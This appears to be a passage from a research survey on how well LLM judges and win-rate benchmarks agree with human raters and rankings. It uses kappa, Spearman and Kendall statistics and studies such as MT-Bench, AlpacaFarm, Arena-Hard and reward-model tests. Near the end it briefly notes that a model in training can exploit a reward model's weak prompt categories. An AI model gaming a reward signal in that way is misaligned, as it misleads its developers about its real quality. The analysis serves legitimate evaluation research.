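Using a judge from another developer removes the most direct link to the training data, but the judge may still not be independent, because developers often train their models on text from other companies' models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because they reason independently, because they saw the same test material, or because they inherited the same habits in training. Agreement alone doesn't show which reason applies.

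Using several judges effectively reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. If one of three judges favors models from its own family and the other two are neutral, averaging their scores cuts the effect to a third. In *CoEval* (2026), leaving out every judge from the tested model's own developer changed no rankings and moved scores by at most 0.016. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, also found that no model gained materially from having its own family among the three judges.

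A panel can't remove a bias that most of its members share. Soumik's five judges preferred formatted text by 10 to 76 points, with an average of 53. For length, the average was 18 points because the judges' preferences partly canceled. One judge can also have too much influence on a pooled result. In *K-Bench*, a single judge determined the order at the top of the combined ranking. Where the two rankings differ, the paper recommends trusting the judge that wasn't a contestant.

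The most useful check on a method trained on a judge's output is a judge that played no part in development, meaning the developer didn't use it to write or score training data or to choose settings or checkpoints. In Wang and colleagues' audits, the gold scores used in training suggested a large improvement, but the win rate from two outside judges barely changed.

It is best to report results from both the judge used in training and an outside judge. If a method gains 14 points with the training judge but 6 with the outside judge, the 8-point difference isn't a precise measure of leakage, because two judges can give different win rates for other reasons. But if a method's lead over its rivals disappears with the outside judge, the original lead is poor evidence that the method is better.

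An outside judge may still share the common preference for formatting and apparent thoroughness. Better instructions may not fix this kind of bias. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on answers from models related to it, changing the prompt left their measure of bias almost unchanged, at 18.3 compared with 17.8. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6, and a statistical correction based on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

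## How often judges and people agree on single comparisons

In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers came to accept model judges largely because of this result.

### GPT-4 and human raters in 2023

Six models, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions. Zheng and colleagues then recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers, and collected about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Agreement is the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first question of each conversation, the results were:

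| Verdicts counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins, losses and ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Wins and losses only | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The well-known agreement figure excludes ties. Leaving ties out reduced the number of GPT-4–human comparisons from 1,343 to 859, and the excluded pairs probably include many of the hardest ones.

The figure also averages over both close and lopsided pairs of models. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time for the most lopsided pairs. For two variants of DPO trained from the same base model, agreement is likely to be at the lower end of that range.

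In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues ran a smaller check with 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, who each compared 25 pairs of summaries. When the comparison was between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, using the prompt that also asked about conciseness, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. PPO at a high temperature usually lost to PPO at temperature 0, and on this easy comparison GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 87% of the time.

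Both studies are dated, since they tested the 2023 version of GPT-4. But it is still common to validate a judge as they did, by comparing how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with each other, using raw agreement rates.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be high even if a judge has little idea which answer is better. Suppose a person and a judge both compare a new method with an old one on 100 prompts:

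| | Person prefers new | Person prefers old | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge prefers new | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge prefers old | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 prompts. But the judge picks the new method 90% of the time and the person 85% of the time, so they would often agree even if each spread those picks over the prompts at random. The expected agreement would be 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two raters actually fill:

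$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.78}{1-0.78}\approx 0.32.$$

In the formula, $p_o$ stands for the 85% on which they actually agreed, and $p_e$ for the 78% that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21–0.40 is fair, 0.41–0.60 is moderate and 0.61–0.80 is substantial. In the example, kappa is low because the judge agreed with the person on only 5 of the 15 prompts where the person preferred the old method.

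Kappa depends on how researchers label the verdicts. If each method appears first half the time and the labels are "first" and "second" instead of "new" and "old", chance agreement is about 50% and the same 100 verdicts give a kappa of 0.70. Both values are valid. The lower one, from the "new" and "old" labels, measures how well the judge identifies the prompts on which the usual winner loses. The higher one also counts agreement that comes from picking the method that usually wins.

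The win rates and agreement rates in the DPO study are enough to calculate approximate kappas, with the two sides of each contest as the labels:

| Contest | GPT-4 and people | Kappa | Two people | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO against PPO | 67% | 0.33 | 65% | 0.28 |
| PPO at high temperature against PPO | 85% | 0.40 | 87% | 0.54 |

Most of the 18-point difference in GPT-4's raw agreement comes from the second contest being so one-sided. In the close contest, GPT-4 seems to have agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other partly because people agreed so little. The samples have only 150 and 100 pairs, so the kappas are rough estimates.

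### Twenty-one judges on three tests

Norman and colleagues repeated this kind of validation on a much larger scale in March and April 2026, with 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts. One protocol compared a single verdict per pair with the human label, another repeated every verdict three to five times in both orders, and the third measured the effects of order and length.

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. On a 100-point scale, each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%.

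Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51 to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. With three equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023 with ties counted.

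So the low kappas don't mean that the judges are worse than earlier reports suggested. People don't agree with each other much more than that. Their 63% agreement with ties counted works out to a kappa of about 0.45. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and found 0.48 between people on MT-Bench and 0.24–0.43 between people and four somewhat older judges. The judges tested in 2026 reached an alpha of 0.36–0.51.

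Agreement between judges and people has improved little since 2023, even though judges have become more capable. JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers to problems such as mathematics and coding, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge based on GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With the prompt used by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 67%, GPT-5.4 reached 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 96%. On MT-Bench, which compares judges' choices with those of human raters, the same four models scored within two points of each other. One likely reason is that the human raters disagree among themselves, which limits how high any judge can score.

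A judge's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked twentieth of 21 on JudgeBench.

High repeatability doesn't make a judge good either. Qwen 3 8B was very repeatable but had a strong order bias. Kimi K2.5 repeated its verdicts less reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had far less order bias and a higher kappa on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

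### Agreement depends on the task

Judges agree with people most when there is something definite to check. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave 54 judges and three trained annotators the same 1,994 answers to score, each with a correct reference answer. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.80. By the paper's criteria, 27 of the judges matched that level, and some agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other. These results apply to checking facts against a reference, which judges don't do in most win-rate tests.

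Judges' agreement with experts in other fields is fairly good on average but uneven. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported raw agreement with medical experts and found a median of 83% and a range of 66% to 96%. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests automatically written literature surveys, reports an average kappa of 0.65 between its judge and experts and 0.70 between experts.

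A judge that agrees fairly well with people overall can still do badly on some criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three judges assess replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with a human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but on single criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, the values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

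Agreement was much lower on everyday programming. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected developers' real choices between two suggestions and tested 13 judges on about 500 choices for each of three tasks. Even after they discarded every verdict that changed with the order of the answers, the best judge matched the developer's choice 68% of the time on code completion, 56% on requested edits and 67% on coding questions in a chat, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

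Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. In chats, judges gave more credit than users did for explanations of the code, and less for details specific to the user's problem. In completions, judges cared more than users did about whether the code was logically correct, and less about whether it was clear. Developers also know things about their project that don't appear in the file, so an outside judge has less information.

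### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Some validation studies report the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores instead of agreement on pairs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider usable. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have given.

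This is because about 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflect this, so they would correlate even if the judge couldn't tell the four answers apart. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time.

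When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, the share of possible improvement rose from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. This supports the usual win-rate design, though the advantage disappeared in a further test with four answers per prompt and a fixed budget. Landesberg takes the dataset's reference scores as given, so these results don't directly measure agreement with people.

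A win rate depends only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a high correlation across prompts is weak evidence that a judge's win rates are sound. Such a correlation is also easy to inflate. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

### When the rater may be wrong

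Defenders of model judges can reply that people are an imperfect standard, so when a judge and a rater disagree, the rater may be wrong. Raters get tired, miss errors and may trust a confident answer they haven't checked. They also share some of the judges' tastes, such as the preference for longer answers found in JudgmentBench.

Sometimes the judge and the person both prefer a wrong answer. One dialogue prompt in the DPO paper asks for the sum of 7 and 2. The DPO model's reply rambled but included the correct answer, 9. The opposing reply, "11", came from a dataset of human preferences, where a person had chosen it over another reply. GPT-4 chose "11" over the DPO model's reply, calling it direct and accurate.

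When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes were probably mistakes, but the raters never saw an equally fluent argument for a wrong verdict, so some of the changes may reflect persuasion.

A rough calculation suggests how much rater error could matter. Assume that every MT-Bench question has one verdict that most people would give, and that each person independently gives it with the same probability $q$. Two people then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Setting this to 81% gives a $q$ of about 89%, so a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a single rater only 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement would mean that it gave the majority verdict on about 94% of questions, more often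 than a typical person. But the calculation fails if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. For example, if both favor long answers too much, they will often agree on the wrong verdict.

A majority vote should be a better reference than one person's judgment, since individual errors mostly cancel. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority 85% of the time, excluding ties, while single raters agreed with it 90% of the time. GPT-4 no longer matches people on this comparison, but the panel was too small to decide the question. There were only about 1.6 votes per question, so the "majority" was often one person. A rater's own vote probably also counted towards the majority, which would favor the human raters.

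More careful raters might also agree with the judge more often. The MT-Bench researchers voted on some of the pairs themselves, and GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time, excluding ties, while the recruited raters agreed with them 83% of the time. This supports the view that some disagreement is rater error. But the researchers also wrote GPT-4's instructions, so they and GPT-4 may have judged answers by similar standards.

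The programming results hold up somewhat better against the reply. If developers' choices were mostly noise, other people couldn't predict them either. On 30 examples per task, Mittal and colleagues asked annotators which suggestion was better and compared their majority vote with the developer's choice:

| Task | Majority of annotators | Best judge, consistent verdicts only |
| --- | --- | --- |
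| Code completion | 83% | 68% |
| Requested edits | 67% | 56% |
| Coding questions in a chat | 70% | 67% |

The annotators did better on all three tasks, and on code completion, at least, the judges were missing something that other people could see. With 30 examples, each human figure has a standard error of 7 to 9 points, so the gaps on the other two tasks could easily be chance. The annotators' own agreement was only 67–83%, so a good part of the disagreement is not due to the judges.

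In comparisons with experts, the claim that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other is best supported where the experts work with a reference answer, as in the study by Han and colleagues. For open-ended preferences, there is too little evidence to confirm that judges match a proper panel. If a judge's choice depends on the order in which the answers appear, that is an error regardless of what the raters think.

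### From single verdicts to a win rate

Someone who wants a win rate doesn't need every verdict to be right. Ignoring ties, let $F$ be the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model and people don't, and $A$ the share on which people pick it and the judge doesn't. Then

$$\text{agreement}=1-(F+A),\qquad \text{judge's win rate}-\text{human win rate}=F-A.$$

Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, and the bias of the win rate on their difference. Suppose people split evenly between a model and its opponent:

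| Errors for the model ($F$) | Errors against it ($A$) | Agreement | Judge's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 16% | 4% | 80% | 62% |
| 15% | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 60% |

The judge with 70% agreement gets the win rate exactly right, while the one with 90% agreement is off by 10 points. Agreement only limits how large the bias can be. With 85% agreement, the judge's win rate could be up to 15 points too low or too high.

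Random judge errors fully cancel only when the true win rate is 50%. If the judge reverses the human verdict on a random 15% of prompts, a model that people prefer 70% of the time loses 10.5 points, gains 4.5, and scores 64%. A model that people prefer 60% of the time scores 57%. The better model still leads, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and detecting it takes about twice as many prompts.

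Averaging over many such verdicts can make a mediocre judge useful. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of judges on mathematics problems, found that some judges favored the more accurate model in over 90% of model pairs, even though they made many mistakes on single problems.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that favor one method. Suppose people like two methods equally well, and each wins 50% against a common opponent. If the judge's errors cancel for the first method, as in the first row of the table, but favor the second, as in the second row, the judge's win rates show a false 12-point lead for the second method. The judge agrees with people 80% of the time for both methods, so a validation study that reported only agreement would not reveal this bias.

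We can use the win rates and agreement rates published in the DPO study to estimate how GPT-4's disagreements with people split between the two sides. In each row, the opponent is PPO at temperature 0.

| Tested model and GPT-4's prompt | Agreement | Errors for the model | Errors against it | GPT-4's win rate | Human win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, simple prompt | 70% | 9.5% | 20.5% | 47% | 58% |
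| DPO, prompt that mentions conciseness | 67% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, prompt that mentions conciseness | 79% | 5% | 16% | 32% | 43% |

For DPO, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often when given the simple prompt, but its win rate put the method people liked less ahead. With the prompt that mentions conciseness, it made more errors, but they were more evenly balanced, so its win rate was closer to the human one. With the conciseness prompt, GPT-4 also agreed with people more often about the supervised model than about DPO, yet it underrated the supervised model by 11 points and DPO by only 4. With 122 human judgments, the 11-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning was 22 points by GPT-4's win rates and 15 by people's votes.

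## Whether judge win rates rank models and methods as people do

Researchers usually validate a judge-based test by its rankings, because many of the judge's errors on single answers cancel out in a win rate. They score a set of models with the judge, rank the same models by human votes, and calculate how closely the two rankings match.

### Measuring how well two rankings match

Spearman's correlation compares each model's position in the two rankings. If there are $n$ models, no ties, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two positions, it is

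$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of models. If both rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then without ties it is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are both 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose people rank five models in the order A, B, C, D, E. If the judge only swaps A and B, Spearman's correlation is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8. If the judge instead moves A from first place to last, Spearman's is 0 and Kendall's is 0.2. Spearman's falls more when one model moves a long way. Kendall's is easier to interpret, because 0.8 means that 90% of pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, and 0.2 means that 60% are.

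Both also depend on which models are compared. Suppose a judge's scores typically miss the true win rates by 5 points. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the ordinary correlation between scores and true values is 0.95. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the correlation is 0.51, even though the judge is equally accurate. A high correlation over very different models therefore doesn't guarantee a high one over similar models.

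### AlpacaFarm's test of method rankings

Dubois and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that ranked alignment methods, not just finished models, using both people and a model judge. With each method, they trained one model on simulated preferences and had the simulated annotators score it, and trained another on crowd workers' preferences and had crowd workers score it. They wanted to test whether a researcher working only in simulation would pick the same methods as one working only with people.

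| Method | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-N answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

People and the simulator ranked these six models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Only one of the 15 pairs was reversed, the two supervised models. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so people's 3.6-point preference for one and the simulator's 2.5-point gap in favor of the other could both be chance. The correlation rose to 0.98 when Dubois and colleagues added outside models ranging from the untuned LLaMA 7B, which people preferred 6.5% of the time,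 to GPT-4, at 69.8%.

These results are from 2023, with a small base model and simple requests, but the design is still good. It supports using a judge to choose a method that the developer will later retrain on human preferences. Many experiments skip the retraining, but in the same paper, a gain measured in simulation disappeared when people did the scoring. In simulation, the PPO model trained on simulated preferences had gained 10 points over its starting point, the smaller supervised model. When people scored them, the PPO model won 43% of its comparisons and the supervised model won 44%. The standard errors are small enough that a 10-point gain would almost certainly have shown up.

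The outcome depended on how the feedback was simulated. For the main experiment, Dubois and colleagues made it as inconsistent as human feedback by using 13 simulated annotators and reversing a quarter of the verdicts. A model trained with PPO on verdicts from a single, more consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50% of comparisons judged by people. So a model can learn something useful from a judge, but the win rate that judge gives it is poor evidence of how much it has learned.

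### Chatbot Arena as the human ranking

Human votes on many models are expensive to collect, so most validation studies use Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The operators fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and publish each model's score on the Elo scale. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that the site had collected over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 systems.

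*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* provides the best-known evidence that judge win rates rank models as people do. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 for raw AlpacaEval win rates and 0.98 for length-controlled ones. The increase wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but both correlations are high even though the two rankings used completely different prompts and raters.

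Li and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard, compared three tests on the same 20 models in April 2024:

| Test | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs separated with confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.92 | 0.78 | 83% |
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.64 | 23% |

The last column is the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals on the test don't overlap. MT-Bench has almost the same Spearman correlation as the other two tests, but with its 80 two-part questions, more than three-quarters of the pairs have overlapping intervals. Judged by correlation alone, it would seem nearly as useful as the others for comparing two models.

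The choice of judge and prompts also made a large difference. On Arena-Hard, Spearman's correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, but 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the correlation was 0.92 on 250 prompts that Li and colleagues' method selected from another collection of user requests, but 0.46 on 250 random prompts from that collection.

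All these figures are dated. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, November 2025) compares 23 mostly newer models. It uses two human rankings from Chatbot Arena in April 2025, the ordinary one and a style-controlled one, in which a regression adjusts the votes for length and formatting.

| Test | Correlation with ordinary ranking | Correlation with style-controlled ranking |
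| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Raw AlpacaEval | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| IFEval | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| AlignEval, labels from GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| AlignEval, labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The drop in AlpacaEval's correlation with human rankings from 0.98 is too large to be chance. Gemma 2 9B had a length-controlled win rate of 44.9% and Llama 3.1 405B had 39.2%, although they were 74th and 22nd in the style-controlled human ranking. Liu and colleagues suggest that the newer, stronger models are harder to rank. Arena-Hard stayed much closer to the human ranking.

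The last three rows of the table raise a more basic doubt about such correlations. IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether an answer obeys simple instructions, mostly about format. AlignEval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, shows the tested model pairs of answers written by others and measures how often it prefers the same one as GPT-4o or Claude. Yet both tests matched the human ranking about as well as the tests in which a judge scores the model's own answers.

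AlignEval works because models that are good at writing tend to be good at judging. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 15 models on both skills with the Arena-Hard prompts. After they discarded the comparisons on which GPT-4o changed its verdict with the order of the answers, about half of the total, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Without this filter, the correlation was 0.79. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it to judge, without improving its answers.

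Almost any decent measure of general capability will rank a mixed group of models roughly as people do. Comparisons of alignment methods usually start from one base model, which removes most of the differences in capability that produce high correlations with human rankings.

### Pairs of models with similar scores

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu and colleagues made this objection precise. Using the published scores of several tests, they calculated each test's Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena twice, first over all pairs of models and then only over pairs with close scores on the test. They counted scores as close if the gap was within the improvement that recent papers typically report, about 2 points for most tests and 0.5 on MT-Bench's 10-point scale.

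| Test | All pairs | Pairs closer than a typical gain | Pairs less than 10 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Raw AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.34 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | – |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| WildBench | 0.82 | too few pairs | 0.44 |

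(MixEval uses questions with known answers, and WildBench uses a judge on difficult requests from real users.)

For length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.87 means that the test and the human votes rank about 93% of all pairs the same way. For pairs less than 2 points apart, 0.20 means that they agree on only 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that improvements this small aren't meaningful.

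Some values in the middle column are very uncertain. Xu and colleagues leave out results based on fewer than 15 pairs, but a correlation from 15 independent pairs still has a standard error of about 0.26. The general pattern is more reliable, because the correlation falls sharply for every test in the table that has enough close pairs.

### Sampling noise or judge bias

Low agreement on close pairs doesn't necessarily mean the judge is biased, because random error reorders them most easily, in both the human ranking and the judge's.

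A rough calculation shows how much of the drop noise could explain. Suppose the judge would rank models exactly as people do if it had unlimited prompts, and that the human ranking has no error. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the gap between two models' win rates has a standard error of 1.8 points if their scores correlate at 0.5, and 2.5 points if they don't correlate at all. If true gaps of every size near zero are equally common, Kendall's correlation would be as follows:

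| Measured gap | Expected from noise alone | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 2 points | 0.30–0.41 | 0.20 |
| Less than 5 points | 0.61–0.72 | 0.52 |
| Less than 10 points | 0.80–0.86 | 0.73 |

Even an unbiased judge would reach a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 on the closest pairs, so noise explains most of the drop that Xu and colleagues found. The actual correlations are lower than an unbiased judge's at all three cut-offs. This gap could come from errors in the human ranking, differences between AlpacaEval's prompts and what visitors type into Chatbot Arena, or judge bias.

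The practical advice about small gains is the same whichever explanation is right, but more prompts would help only if the cause is noise. Noise is a much bigger problem on a set of 100 prompts. Under the same assumptions, with a correlation of 0.5, an unbiased judge would correctly rank pairs less than 2 points apart only about 58% of the time.

Splitting the prompts into random halves and having the judge rank the models on each half can help separate noise from bias. If the two rankings order closely matched models differently, the results are too noisy to show anything about bias. If the rankings agree with each other but not with people's, adding more prompts won't help. It also helps to show people and the judge the same answers, so that a difference in prompts isn't mistaken for a difference in preference.

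Another approach, used by Li and colleagues, is to credit only statistically clear agreement. A pair of models scores 1 if the test and Chatbot Arena both separate them with confidence and agree on the order, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either can't separate them with confidence. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 82.5% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. These averages probably leave out pairs that Chatbot Arena couldn't separate, since Arena-Hard separated only 87.4% of all pairs and couldn't otherwise have averaged 90.9%. Confident disagreements between judge and people must have been rare among these 20 models, but most clearly separated pairs are far apart in quality, so the result is weak evidence about close ones.

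Gao and colleagues compared 18 models and dropped every pair whose Chatbot Arena intervals overlapped, so noise in the human votes can't explain much of the remaining disagreement between the judge and people. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, Kendall's correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.75 over all pairs, but about 0.25 lower for pairs within roughly 40 Arena points of each other.

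A lead of 40 Arena points means people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. On 805 prompts, 56% is more than three standard errors from an even split, so a judge with the same preferences would rarely misorder such a pair. It could still misorder closer pairs in the group. Noise in the judge's win rates is therefore a less convincing explanation here than for the AlpacaEval pairs less than 2 points apart, and some real disagreement between the judge and the voters seems likely.

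That disagreement may come partly from the prompts. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, the Arena-Hard prompts, which came from Chatbot Arena's own users, gave a higher correlation than the AlpacaEval prompts under every scoring rule reported with GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Their experiments also show how much the format of the verdict can matter. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama 3.1 70B reached a Spearman correlation of 0.90 when it picked the better answer, but 0.50 when it chose among five degrees of preference. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.82. For a fixed number of verdicts, more prompts with fewer comparisons on each gave better rankings than the reverse, as the standard error formulas would predict.

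### A single opponent or several

Xu and colleagues also tested whether using a fixed opponent distorts the ranking, starting with human votes alone (55,000 public votes on 64 models). For each of ten models, they kept only the votes that included it, ranked the other models by their win rate against it, and compared that ranking with the one from all votes. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.40 when the opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, the standard opponent in AlpacaEval 2.0, to 0.58 when it was the weaker Claude Instant 1.

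These correlations are surprisingly low, given that both sides of the comparison are human judgments, but small samples probably explain much of the gap. Each of the ten opponents took part in about 3,400 to 7,400 votes. Spread over 63 other models, that is only about 55 to 117 votes per win rate, which gives a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points. Noise can't be the only cause, because GPT-4 Turbo had the most votes and the lowest correlation. It was probably too strong to separate the weaker models well.

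With a model judge on AlpacaEval, changing the opponent made less difference. Xu and colleagues tried 20 opponents on 46 tested models and sorted the opponents into four groups by strength. The average correlation over all pairs was between 0.71 and 0.75 in every group. For pairs less than 2 points apart, it was between −0.01 and 0.14, so no group of opponents made the judge good at ranking close pairs.

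Averaging over several opponents looked more promising on WildBench, which uses three. For pairs less than 2 points apart, the correlations with single opponents were −0.43, −0.33 and 0.00, while the combined score reached 0.46. But the combined score uses three times as many verdicts. When Xu and colleagues mixed opponents on AlpacaEval without adding verdicts, the correlation for such pairs stayed below 0.1. Extra opponents seem to have helped only when they added verdicts, which fits the view that noise is a large part of the problem. The evidence is weak, though, because WildBench has only 21 models and few close pairs.

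### Nine versions of one model, compared by people

The studies above mostly compare unrelated models, but alignment research needs to compare versions of one model that differ only in their tuning. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) created several such versions and asked people which they preferred.

Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the answers with each of nine reward models. For each reward model, they paired its top-scoring answer with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with DPO. Everything except the reward model stayed the same. In September 2024 they put the nine tuned models on Chatbot Arena under neutral names, together with three untuned Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

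The tuned models scored close together, from 1172 to 1216, with 95% intervals of about 10 points to either side. The untuned starting model scored 1178, so five of the nine tuned versions scored higher than it and four slightly lower. On the Elo scale, the best version would win about 55% of the time against the starting model and about 56% against the worst version. More than 2,000 votes per model were enough to distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but not neighboring versions. A test with 100 prompts would usually fail to detect even the largest of these differences.

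Frick and colleagues then looked for measures of a reward model that take little compute and would have predicted these human scores. The best was accuracy, the share of 16,038 answer pairs from Chatbot Arena on which the reward model preferred the same answer as the human voter. Their benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the human outcome. Accuracy did slightly better, at about 0.80, when they gave most weight to the reward model's weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model is weak.

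How well the reward models ranked 20 well-known models, measured by Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, had almost no relation to the outcome. Their scores on RewardBench, until then the standard test for reward models, were negatively correlated with it. If this holds generally, a high rank correlation over many models, which researchers usually give as evidence for a judge, is a poor guide to whether the judge's preferences are useful for training.

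With only nine models, the correlations are imprecise. A correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and one near zero is compatible with true values up to about 0.65 in either direction. Frick and colleagues also examined a dozen measures over a dozen types of data, so the best result would probably be weaker in a repeat. The experiment tests how well reward models work for training, so it is only indirect evidence about judge win rates. A direct test would also have had a model judge compare the nine tuned versions, which the published analysis doesn't include.

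The 16,038 votes do provide a useful test of judges on ordinary models, because the judges saw the same answers as the voters:

| Judge and instructions | Agreement with single votes | Spearman over 20 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Arena-Hard instructions | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 0.85 |

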